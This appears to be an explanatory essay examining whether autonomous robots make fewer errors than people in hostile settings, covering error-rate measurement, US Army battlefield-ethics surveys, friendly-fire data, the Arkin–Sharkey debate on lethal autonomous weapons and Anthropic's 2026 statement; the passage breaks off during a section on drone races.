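# Do autonomous robots make fewer errors than people in unstructured, hostile environments?

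## What is being compared and how errors are counted

Autonomous robots are machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and carry out a task without a person directing each step. Engineers have built or proposed them for dangerous and poorly mapped places, such as collapsed buildings, mines, damaged reactors, caves, battlefields and the surfaces of other planets. One argument for sending them is that losing a machine is less serious than losing a person. The other is that a machine will make fewer errors than a person doing the same work because it does not get tired or frightened.

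That claim is empirical, so counting errors should settle it, but the answer can depend on which robots, errors and people are counted. A person controls many of the robots that are described as autonomous. "Error" covers both a broken axle and a shot fired at the wrong person. The person being compared with the robot may be standing in the rubble, sitting at a screen a mile away, or only watching.

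### Who is steering

A factory arm that repeats one tested movement is automatic rather than autonomous, because it makes no decisions. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues call a system autonomous only if it selects and carries out its own actions through at least one of four functions: planning, execution control (following a plan and reacting when a step fails), recognition of the situation, and diagnosis of its own faults. Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance and makes its decisions. Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can redirect or stop it. One robot can pass through all of these modes in an afternoon, for example by keeping its own balance on the stairs and then waiting for a person to choose a door.

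People have often controlled the robots used in disaster work. In *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, a talk from about 2019 that draws on her rescue-robot work at Texas A&M University, Robin Murphy showed robots in these settings and said that people had teleoperated all of them. She argued that real-time autonomy is very hard in these conditions and that people watching the displays notice things that matter for getting victims out. Operators also switch the autonomy off.

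An onlooker may not be able to tell whether a robot is autonomous or teleoperated. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet on whether a robot arm would put a water bottle in the trash. A person was teleoperating the arm in every video, but the researchers did not mention this to the participants.

Military definitions of autonomy depend on who chooses the target. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person step in and end an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance, software that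 steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, therefore counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. So does a vehicle that drives itself across country but fires only at targets its operator selected.

These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the US military had already revised its targeting doctrine that April to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

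A robot that can act autonomously may still be used under human control. Anyone compiling error rates has to know which mode the robot was in, because an error-free record under human control is mostly evidence about the operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can run a whole mission cycle alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. In other cases the mode is disputed. Some analysts concluded from the reported use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya that it had attacked with full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes this.

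### Unstructured, and hostile in two ways

An unstructured environment is one that nobody arranged for the machine. Murphy gives it four features. It is deconstructed, meaning that something has destroyed or damaged its structure, so prior knowledge of it is likely to be wrong. It is irregular, with physical characteristics that vary from place to place. It is also unpredictable, and it changes over time, for instance with nightfall or fog. A robot that relies on the floor plan of a collapsed building may do worse than one with no plan. Trained software can also fail when conditions differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Murphy reports that image-recognition work for the 2015 Blanco River floods in Texas did not carry over to a different season and different vegetation.

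Whether an environment is unstructured is separate from whether it is hostile. A forest is unstructured but mostly harmless, while the inside of a working reactor is deadly even though it is tidy and fully mapped. "Hostile" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. An environment can be physically hostile, meaning that heat, radiation, dust or water damages machines and people, or it can contain an opponent who is trying to make them fail.

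Past error rates are less reliable against opponents than against physical hazards such as radiation, because opponents adapt to the robot. If a machine has failed once every hundred hours in a hot, dusty tunnel, that rate is a fair guide to the next hundred hours in a similar tunnel. But an opponent who discovers that a painted sheet fools the camera will paint more sheets, and last month's error rate will no longer apply. The Department of Defense therefore requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". People also face adaptive opponents and fall for decoys, so a fair test has to let the opponent adapt to both the robot and the people.

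Lussier and colleagues distinguish between adverse situations that a system's designers specified and those they did not foresee, a distinction that applies to either kind of hostility. A system may cope with the specified situations but not the unforeseen ones. Most trials test foreseen situations, because someone has to think of a hazard before including it in a trial, but unforeseen ones are a large part of the work in an unstructured environment.

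### What can go wrong

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Lussier and colleagues define a fault as the cause, an error as the resulting wrong state inside the system, and a failure as the event in which the service departs from what it should be. For example, dust on a robot's lens is a fault. If the dust makes the robot's map show clear floor where there is a hole, that is an error, and if the robot then falls in, that is a failure. Faults can lie dormant and errors can go undetected for a long time, so a robot with no recorded failures may only have been lucky in the routes it took. Comparisons with people mostly use "error" in the everyday sense, to mean a wrong outcome.

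For such comparisons it helps to sort failures by where they arise:

- In a hardware failure something physical gives out, such as a track, a battery or a radio.
- In a perception failure the machine misreads the scene.
- In a decision failure it has the scene right and chooses badly.
- In a failure of human-machine interaction the person and the machine misunderstand each other, as when an operator misreads a display or believes the robot is in another mode.

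The failures on this list can have different kinds of causes. Lussier and colleagues divide faults into physical faults, design faults that developers introduce unintentionally, and interaction faults, which may be accidental (an operator's slip) or malicious (an intruder). When an enemy's decoy draws fire, for example, the failure is in perception and the cause is a malicious interaction.

Only perception and decision failures bear directly on whether machines judge better than people. If the question is whether the job gets done, hardware failures count too, but so do the person's twisted ankles and dead torch batteries. Interaction failures are harder to classify because they can't be assigned to the person or the robot alone. Murphy estimates that unstructured environments effectively double the operator's cognitive workload. If a tired operator steers a robot into a shaft because the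 camera sits at an odd height, blaming only one of them understates the other's part in the failure. The Department of Defense avoids this problem by defining failure at the level of the whole system. Its list of causes includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, software mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations.

Observers also disagree about whether a failure has happened. Violette and colleagues borrowed three categories from the psychology of human error. In a slip, the agent has the right plan but executes it badly; in a lapse, it loses a correct plan partway through; and in a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. One of their mistake videos showed the robot arm smoothly dropping a reusable thermos into the trash instead of the disposable bottle, and 42% of viewers took it for a success. Viewers' confidence in the robot hardly changed after that video (+0.19 on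 a scale from −5 to 5), but it fell by 3.40 points after a slip in which the arm fumbled the right bottle. The statistical evidence for a difference between failure types was weak once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The 42% is still troubling, because field reports will tend to leave out failures in which a robot smoothly carries out the wrong task, so whoever counts errors has to write down what success means before the robot starts.

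### Misses, false alarms and rates

A miss means failing to detect something that is there. A false alarm means reporting something that is not there, or treating a harmless thing as a target or a danger. The miss rate is misses divided by real threats, and the false alarm rate is false alarms divided by harmless sightings. A single "accuracy" figure combines the two and does not show how common threats were in the test. Murphy wants robust autonomy to come with both rates, so that a team knows what to expect before it relies on the machine.

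Any count of errors has to include tasks left undone, because a robot can reach zero false alarms by never reporting anything. For this reason, the Department of Defense specifies that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging a target, and asks for acceptable risk "while meeting mission objectives".

Breakdowns and accidents are usually measured by the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by exposure in missions, hours or kilometres. When exposure is measured in time, the inverse of the failure rate is the mean time between failures. Five robots that each work 40 hours and fail eight times between them have a mean time between failures of 200 ÷ 8 = 25 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a ten-hour search without one is e^(−10/25), or about 67%, and the chance of lasting the full 25 hours is only 37%. A failure matters more at the bottom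 of a mine, where the first one may end the mission, than in a warehouse, where a technician resets the machine.

Which machine is more reliable can depend on whether failures are counted per hour or per kilometre. For example, a crawler that covers 1 km an hour and fails every 20 hours would fail half as often per hour as a rover that covers 4 km an hour and fails every 10 hours, but the rover would travel 40 km between failures and the crawler only 20 km. Supervisors' interventions also need to be counted separately from accidents, because an accident log will not show that somebody stopped a robot at the edge of a shaft, even though there would have been an accident without that person.

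### Which person, and on what terms

The human baseline is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, and it depends on whether they work on the scene, operate a robot remotely or supervise a machine. Someone on the scene can hear a voice under the concrete, smell gas, and move a plank to look behind it, but may also be exhausted, frightened and barely able to see through a mask. A remote operator is safe but works through cameras, with what Murphy calls unnatural viewpoints, and may have a delayed or broken signal. A supervisor does little for long periods, then has to notice a critical moment, and is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

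Each comparator suits a different question. Comparing the robot with a person on the scene helps decide whether to send a machine in place of a firefighter or a soldier. Comparing it with a remote operator of the same machine helps decide whether software should replace manual control. When a person supervises the robot, the comparison is between the pair's errors and those either would make alone. Evidence from one comparison does not transfer to the others. The number of people also matters. Murphy's rule of thumb is that two people are nine times as effective as one, so a comparison with a lone operator favors the robot.

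Whichever person it is, four things have to match.

Robots and people must be compared on the same complete task. If a robot handles the easy rooms and hands the difficult ones to a human, its error rate will look better than the human's. Murphy's demand that autonomy cover "the entire task, not just the easy part" in effect rules out this way of counting errors.

The person and the machine should also have the same information. If a machine with a thermal camera beats a person using the naked eye, the result shows that thermal cameras are useful. A comparison of judgement should use the same images for both. Comparing complete systems as they would be deployed is also legitimate, provided nobody credits the result to the software.

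Error counts are comparable only if both groups had similar exposure, meaning a similar amount of work under similar conditions. Murphy lists five things that can depart from normal: the robot, the mission, the robot's workspace, the operator, and the operator's workspace. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, everything but the robot had changed, and the operators were coping with jet lag, stress, protective clothing and a major secondary earthquake. Comparing errors made under those conditions with errors made by a rested team at a test site would reveal little.

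Finally, both sides of the comparison must give each kind of error the same weight, because the weights can change which side does better even when the error counts are undisputed.

### Ten threats in a thousand sightings

Suppose a sentry post logs 1,000 sightings, of which 10 are real threats and 990 are harmless. A machine detects 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless sightings. A person detects 80% and raises a false alarm on 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

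| | Threats caught | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 15% |
| Person | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 45% |

The machine is the better detector, but it makes about four times as many errors as the person. Its 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 990 harmless sightings, produces about 50 false alarms, or about five for every threat in the sample.

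Whether the machine or the person does better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let a miss do harm M and a false alarm harm F. The machine's errors then do M + 49.5F of harm and the person's do 2M + 9.9F, so the machine does better only if a miss is more than 39.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. In mine clearing it easily is, because a false alarm means some minutes of careful digging and a miss may mean losing a leg, so the machine is the right choice. If an alarm triggers a shot, a false one can kill a bystander, and hardly anyone would accept 40 dead bystanders to stop one more attacker, so the same machine, with the same error rates, is the wrong choice.

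The break-even weight of a missed threat, measured in false alarms, also depends on how rare threats are. If p is the share of sightings that are threats, the weight is (1 − p)/p multiplied by the gap in false alarm rates and divided by the gap in detection rates. At 1% this is 99 × 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 39.6, and at 10% it drops to 3.6. Once threats exceed about 29% of sightings, the machine makes fewer errors even if misses and false alarms count equally. In a test set that is half threats and half harmless objects, it would make 75 errors per thousand against the person's 105. Its makers could then truthfully say that it outperformed the person, although it would still make about four times as many errors as the person at the sentry post, where 1% of sightings are threats.

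Both pairs of rates depend on how readily the machine or person raises an alarm. A detector usually gives each sighting a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but adds misses, and people shift in the same way when their orders change from "report anything" to "be sure". A better test would set both to the same false alarm rate and then compare the share of threats each detects. If the machine still caught more than 80% of threats at a 1% false alarm rate, it would perform better regardless of how misses and false alarms were weighted.

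If the person checks only what the machine flags, and their errors are independent, the pair would confirm 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 threats and about half a false alarm. That makes 3.3 errors, far fewer than either makes alone, though the misses rise to 2.8. Independence is a generous assumption, because fog hides the same intruder from both of them and automation bias pulls the person towards agreeing with the machine.

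The example so far assumes that nobody at the post is in danger. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, the machine's errors total 59.5 units and the person's 29.9, so the person is clearly better. But if the person is in the open, with some chance of dying over the thousand sightings, and a death counts as 1,000 units, the machine becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 3% (leaving aside the loss of a robot). It still makes four times as many errors. The danger changes the decision about whom to send but not the error rates, so we can't conclude that the robot makes fewer errors just because it is the better one to send.

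A remote operator complicates the comparison further. If working through a camera lowers the operator's detection rate to 70% and doubles the false alarm rate to 2%, the errors total 30 + 19.8 = 49.8 units, still less than the machine's 59.5, and nobody is in danger. Danger to people is a strong reason to send a machine, but whether the machine should also make the decisions depends on how it compares with the remote operator, who is already safe.

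## How people err in combat, and the argument that robots could do better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that robots could kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do. His argument starts from soldiers' own record, citing histories of atrocity and a survey in which the US Army asked its troops in Iraq how they treated civilians. The survey is the closest he has to a measured human baseline.

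### What soldiers in Iraq reported

From 2003, the Army sent teams of mental health specialists to survey its troops in Iraq. The fourth team, in August and September 2006, was the first to ask about battlefield ethics. It collected questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Sun Journal, 2007). A fifth team asked soldiers the same questions a year later. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compares the soldiers' answers from the two years, some of which are shown below. Rules of engagement are the orders that tell troops when they may fire.

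| Soldiers who reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or cursing non-combatants | 37% | 34% |
| Damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| That members of their unit "ignore" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| That they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

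The answers on attitudes drew more attention. *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment* (Wood, 2007), a military news release, reported that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that these troops had seen friends killed, that anger was a normal reaction, and that they had not acted on such thoughts. Her last claim may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% of respondents who, according to the same release, admitted mistreating non-combatants or needlessly damaging property.

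Even the 10% figure is puzzling, because it covers theft, assault and property damage by soldiers and Marines together, yet 13% of the soldiers admitted to property damage alone. Both figures could be unadjusted only if almost no Marines admitted to any of these acts. Statistical adjustment probably explains the mismatch, since the fifth team's report, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), gives an adjusted figure of 10.9% for property damage in 2006.

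The table includes no killings. The teams asked soldiers whether they would report a comrade who killed an innocent person, but the published questions on conduct don't cover whether anyone in the unit had killed one. The surveys therefore provide no rate for the killing of innocent people, the error that matters most to Arkin's argument. The percentages also count soldiers who did something at least once, regardless of how many civilians they met, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per encounter.

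The survey also has problems that the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General acknowledged. Nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local commanders and medical staff chose which companies and soldiers took part, mostly from fighting units, so the answers do not represent the roughly 138,000 Army soldiers then in Iraq. The team therefore preferred comparing groups and years to estimating how common misconduct was. Sampling mostly fighting units probably makes the percentages too high for the Army as a whole, while soldiers' reluctance to confess makes them too low, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

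Arkin's argument also depends on misconduct coming from conditions that a machine would not share, such as fear, anger and exhaustion. The 2007 survey gives this some support. Among junior male soldiers who spent all their time outside the base, 19.1% of those who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 9.9% of the others (both figures are adjusted estimates). But when Warner and colleagues studied one brigade more closely, the link between post-traumatic stress and mistreatment disappeared once they adjusted for combat exposure, with the odds ratio falling from 4.22 to 1.00. Each additional point on their 45-point scale of combat exposure was associated with about 7% higher odds of mistreatment, so ten more points were associated with roughly double the odds.

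This analysis rests on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment, and combat exposure is an imperfect measure of fear because it also brings grief, rage at the loss of a friend, and more contact with civilians. Misconduct also did not follow danger from one year to the next. Between 2006 and 2007, the adjusted share of soldiers who had come under attack or ambush fell from 66.2% to 52.2%, but the share who damaged property did not fall (10.9% in 2006 and 13.6% in 2007, a difference just short of statistical significance). Soldiers were certainly tired, reporting an average of 5.6 hours of sleep a day in 2007, and those who were short of sleep reported more problems at work.

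Human conduct, the baseline for comparison with robots, can also improve. After the 2007 survey, the division's commander ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Officers and sergeants led their own subordinates in 60 to 90 minutes of discussion of clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share reporting unnecessary property damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who had seen a comrade brutalise a non-combatant fell from 8.6% to 2.9%. Hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. The share willing to report mistreatment rose from 36% to 59%.

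The study had no untrained control group, and soldiers who have just learned what their leaders want to hear may admit to less misconduct. The researchers thought this unlikely, given the anonymity and the delay. They also noted that conduct usually got worse with time in Iraq. But the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General reported that unethical behaviour improved in the last four months of a deployment, and the second survey came at about month 11 or 12 of 15, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training. If the training caused even half of it, an hour or so of conversation substantially lowered the human error rate that a robot would have to beat.

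### Fire on their own side

Soldiers also shoot the wrong people while trying to follow the rules. The best-counted victims are fellow soldiers, because armies record the deaths of their own troops far more carefully than those of foreign civilians. Even so, published estimates of deaths and injuries from friendly fire, or fratricide, differ by a factor of ten or more, so they are hard to use as a measure of human error under pressure.

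The counts of US friendly-fire casualties in the 1991 Gulf War are fairly solid. The Los Angeles Times' *The Particular Pain of ‘Friendly Fire’* (1991) reports the Pentagon's revised figures, in which American fire killed 35 of the 148 US service members who died in action and injured 72 of the 467 who were wounded. That is 24% of the deaths, 15% of the wounded and 17% of the two combined. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, uses the same 24% figure. StrategyPage's *Friendly Fire Comes Out Of The Closet* (2011) attributes 49% of casualties in the same war to friendly fire, but it gives no method, and the figure is inconsistent with the Pentagon's counts.

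Friendly-fire rates in earlier wars are less certain. *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, by the army colonel Steinweg, recounts that officers long accepted an estimate that friendly fire caused less than 2% of casualties. Steinweg used small medical studies to test that figure, and urged the armed forces to acknowledge how large the problem was. A Canadian wartime study of Operation Veritable, the Allied offensive in the Rhineland in 1945, attributed between 7% and 21% of Allied casualties to friendly artillery. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the historian Dermot Rooney estimates about 15%, not far below the 19% caused by German small arms. For Vietnam, Stars and Stripes (2003) attributes 5% to 10% of deaths to friendly fire, while StrategyPage attributes 39% of casualties to it.

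The figures for recent wars depend just as much on what is counted. StrategyPage (2010) counted 55 friendly-fire incidents in the US Army since September 2001, which caused 30 deaths, about 1% of all combat deaths. A year later the same site put friendly fire at 7% of casualties in Iraq. Deaths and casualties are different totals, and neither article explains its sources well enough to reconcile the two percentages.

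Even with better counting, friendly fire as a share of casualties would be a flawed measure of error, because it also depends on how many people the enemy hits. In the Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans in action, and other causes, chiefly the enemy, killed 113. Had those other causes killed ten times as many while the Americans made the same mistakes, the friendly-fire share would have been 35 in 1,165, or 3%. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 congressional study, makes the related point that fratricide becomes relatively more important as losses to the enemy fall. None of these estimates is a true failure rate, which would divide mistaken attacks by all attacks or by all decisions about whether to fire.

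Fragile radio links between infantry and artillery contributed to the friendly-fire losses in Operation Veritable. A gunner without radio contact would shell the same position whether calm or frightened, and a robot that relied on the same radio to locate friendly troops would have the same problem. These casualties are therefore at least as strong an argument for better communications and identification as for taking people out of the decision.

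### Shooting decisions under threat and without sleep

Experiments can supply the denominator for an error rate, which battle records lack, because the researcher decides how many armed and unarmed people appear. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans ran such an experiment with 36 police officers in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012). Suspects appeared suddenly on a screen and either fired a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a cannon beside the screen could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers, and in the other it was off.

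With the cannon on, the officers were more inclined to shoot, hit more surrendering suspects and aimed less accurately. Their gaze hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them. In terms of the sentry-post example, fear lowered the threshold for raising an alarm, which is understandable when missing a real threat would hurt the person deciding.

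Larsen's *Decision Making by Military Students Under Severe Stress* (2001) reports a harsher test of how fatigue affects decisions. An instructor ordered Norwegian cadets, who had barely slept for days on a combat course, to fire on an area where they expected dummies. People were there instead, though the weapons could not harm them. More than half of the cadets fired. The result reflects obedience as well as exhaustion, but exhausted soldiers in a real war get orders too.

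These studies of police officers and trainees are small, they don't compare people with machines, and a plastic pellet is a much milder threat than a rifle bullet. But they show that threat can change a shooting decision even when the information on the screen stays the same, which the Army surveys could not show.

### Arkin's argument

Arkin makes his case in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* and in a shorter piece for a computing magazine, Arkin (2015). Both start from the premise that soldiers break the laws of war often enough to set a low standard for robots to beat. His explanations include revenge after heavy losses, high turnover of commanders, dehumanising names for the enemy, poor training, unclear orders, youth, pressure for a high body count, and pleasure in killing. He expresses respect for soldiers and says that modern war puts them in conditions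 no human being was designed for.

Arkin's argument applies to only some of the causes of misconduct he lists. A robot doesn't want revenge, but it takes orders from the same commanders, and if they want a high body count, they can set its thresholds accordingly. Unclear orders and a poorly defined enemy would cause at least as much trouble with a robot as with a soldier. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the misconduct comes from causes that a robot would remove.

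Arkin also argues that robots do not need to protect themselves as soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. Since a robot can wait and a commander can sacrifice it, Arkin says it could follow a policy of first doing no harm instead of "shoot first, ask questions later." The police experiment supports him here, since the threat of return fire led people to make this sort of self-protective error.

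But a remote operator is just as safe and can also wait before firing. Arkin mentions abuses with Predator and Reaper drones that happened with a human operator in charge, which suggests that physical safety alone doesn't make people careful. Waiting can also mean missing threats, and Arkin's own standard is that the robot must follow the law better without a loss in mission performance. When robots work alongside soldiers, as he recommends, the soldiers are still in danger, so a robot that holds its fire may be risking a person's life rather than its own hardware.

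The argument also assumes that designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud human judgement. Arkin adds that a robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the habit of interpreting new information to fit existing beliefs. His example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The anxious police officers who fired based on what they expected showed the same habit on a smaller scale. It is less clear that machines avoid it, because patterns learned from training data also shape how recognition software interprets a new scene, even though the software has no emotions.

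Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, argued the opposite in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It said that emotions also restrain killing, because a soldier may feel compassion for a frightened child and refuse an order that a machine would carry out. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, answers this kind of objection in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare the machine with an idealised person who deliberates, feels compassion and sees clearly, whereas psychological research on people under stress gives a much less flattering picture. The Army surveys give his argument limited support. Fewer than half of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, so we can't assume that soldiers will act humanely.

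Heller's reply shows that a critic who invokes human mercy has to demonstrate how often soldiers show it, but it doesn't supply an error rate for any machine. The survey data on misconduct can't settle how often soldiers show mercy either, because they include no count of the times a soldier had grounds to shoot and didn't.

The argument depends mostly on robots seeing better than people. Arkin writes that they may eventually pierce the fog of war better than humans ever could. He expects future machines to combine data from cameras, wall-penetrating radar, acoustic and seismic sensors, and reports from distant sources before firing, faster than any person could.

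Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading critic, doubts that sensing is the obstacle. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that a machine could follow an instruction not to shoot civilians only if it had a precise specification of a civilian, which the law does not provide. International law defines civilians largely as people who are not combatants, and leaves the rest to judgement about what people are doing and why. A farmer carrying a rifle to guard his sheep and a fighter carrying one to an ambush differ in intention and context, but they can look identical to every sensor on Arkin's list.

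Sharkey also doubts that robots could apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no agreed unit for measuring either the harm or the advantage, so a machine has nothing to compute. People have no such unit either, but they make the judgement anyway and can be held to account for it, though this doesn't guarantee that they judge correctly.

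Arkin concedes much of this. He says that telling legitimate targets from others in the field and recognizing people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering are profound technological challenges. But he argues that a robot does not need to reproduce all of human moral reasoning to follow the law better than humans do, and he sees "no fundamental scientific barriers". He points out that supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars once seemed impossible too.

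A robot that holds its fire whenever it is unsure would partly answer the first doubt, since it would need to identify only the few people who are unmistakably attacking, not every civilian. It would also miss many of the fighters. On proportionality, a commander could make the judgement in advance and set limits on where and when the machine may fire. But that judgement would be a person's, and it would be out of date if a family later moved into the target building. Sharkey's objection therefore applies most strongly to machines that decide for themselves as the scene changes, which are the ones Arkin most wants to distinguish from ordinary munitions.

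Arkin thinks battle already moves too fast for people to make sound decisions, and he counts the speed of machine decisions as an advantage. He also wants a person to be able to override the robot while it is operating. But faster decisions make an override harder to use, because the person needs time to notice a mistake and intervene.

Arkin's last premise is the most modest, and the surveys support it best. A robot working with a squad could record what everyone does and report violations, and its presence might restrain the soldiers. The survey answers from 2006 and 2007 show that soldiers are poor at reporting one another, so this monitoring would be useful, but an unarmed camera could also do it. Arkin also welcomes software that would advise soldiers on ethical decisions, which would likewise leave the decision to fire with them.

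### Narrow missions and what would follow

Arkin would confine such robots to high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and exclude counterinsurgency. They would have to keep to moral standards only in the situations they were designed for, which he calls "bounded morality". His examples are clearing rooms, fighting snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone.

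These limits make the argument more plausible but its evidence less relevant. In an empty strip of land that everyone knows is forbidden, nearly anyone who appears is a potential threat, so there is a smaller share of the harmless sightings that ruined the machine's score at the sentry post. Room clearing is an odd inclusion on the list, since there may be families in the rooms. A more serious problem is that the survey Arkin cites describes soldiers in Iraq, who were fighting the kind of counterinsurgency from which he would exclude his robots. Nobody has shown that soldiers guarding a demilitarised perimeter make nearly as many errors.

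Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who opposes these weapons, accepts in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that telling targets apart is easier in narrow domains with few civilians. But he objects to calling a machine acceptable because it would commit fewer violations than people. That standard assumes a consequentialist ethics, in which acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes. Much of the ethics of war doesn't judge acts this way. A soldier who deliberately shoots one prisoner isn't excused because the unit he replaced used to shoot two. If people have a claim not to have a machine decide on their death, they still have that claim even if using machines means fewer deaths.

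Arkin's own text contains a partial answer to Sparrow. He holds that existing law already forbids these systems until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality, so in his view a robot must meet a legal threshold as well as outperform a soldier. This does not address Sparrow's deeper point about respect, but that point does not settle whether robots or soldiers shoot fewer bystanders. Consequentialists need data on that question, and even people who reject consequentialism entirely can ask it, though the two sides disagree about what to do with the answer.

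Arkin has never claimed to have built robots that keep the law better than soldiers do. He describes his laboratory's work, which the US Army partly funded, as baby steps towards a prototype tested in simulation, and he does not claim that the prototype can be used in the field. He says such robots are attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He favours a moratorium on deployment in the meantime and says he is not averse to a ban if the goal proves out of reach. His argument is therefore a research hypothesis, though he holds it with some confidence, and by 2015 he was "convinced" that machines could ultimately behave more ethically than soldiers.

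One of Arkin's arguments for that confidence is poor. He suggests that researchers who deny that robots could ever exceed human conduct in narrow battlefield situations must believe that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. That does not follow. A machine could do outstanding mathematics and still be unable to tell a surrendering man from one reaching for a grenade, because the scene may lack the necessary evidence or nobody may have collected the data to train it. A better argument is that people err for identifiable reasons, some of which do not apply to machines. Whether machines make fewer errors than people still has to be tested.

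### Anthropic's statement of February 2026

More than a decade after Arkin first made the argument, Anthropic, which supplies its Claude models to the US military, was in a contract dispute with the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said the company would not knowingly provide a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk.

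The claim applies only to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude. It doesn't cover the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy describes as able to search, track and engage by itself, because the gun works without such a model. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without any human involvement. The Pentagon's directive uses a broader category that includes operator-supervised weapons. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thinks fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence. He objects that the frontier AI of early 2026 is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that they lack proper oversight and guardrails.

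Amodei also compares such weapons with people, writing that without proper oversight they cannot be relied on for the critical judgement that professional troops "exhibit every day". This resembles the idealised picture of soldiers that Heller criticises. The Army's surveys suggest that soldiers' judgement varies a good deal with combat and leadership, and Amodei gives no error rate for soldiers or for Claude. His statement is still some evidence, because the company knows its own models and was refusing a use that a major customer wanted. But it was also defending its side of a negotiation, and outsiders can't check its assessment without the tests behind it.

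According to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was a party to the dispute, the Department would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models and remove the safeguards in question. He reports that it threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. It had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. As he describes it, the government's demand was about who decides how the models are used, and it did not address how often an autonomous weapon would be wrong.

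## Trials in which machines and people faced the same task

Neither Arkin nor Amodei gives an error rate for a machine. Controlled trials can measure one, and researchers and armed forces have run such trials in fast flying, searching and military planning. Machines have won most clearly in flying, where a few have beaten world champions.

### Drone races

A racing drone is a small aircraft with four rotors. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers it through a series of gates as fast as possible. For years autonomous drones were far slower than human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first autonomous races, held alongside a robotics conference, rose from 0.6 metres a second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019, about jogging pace. Later in 2019 a team from Delft University of Technology won a million-dollar contest for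 faster autonomous drones and then raced its drone against a professional pilot, Gabriel Kocher. The drone took 11 seconds and Kocher took six, according to Fortune (2019).

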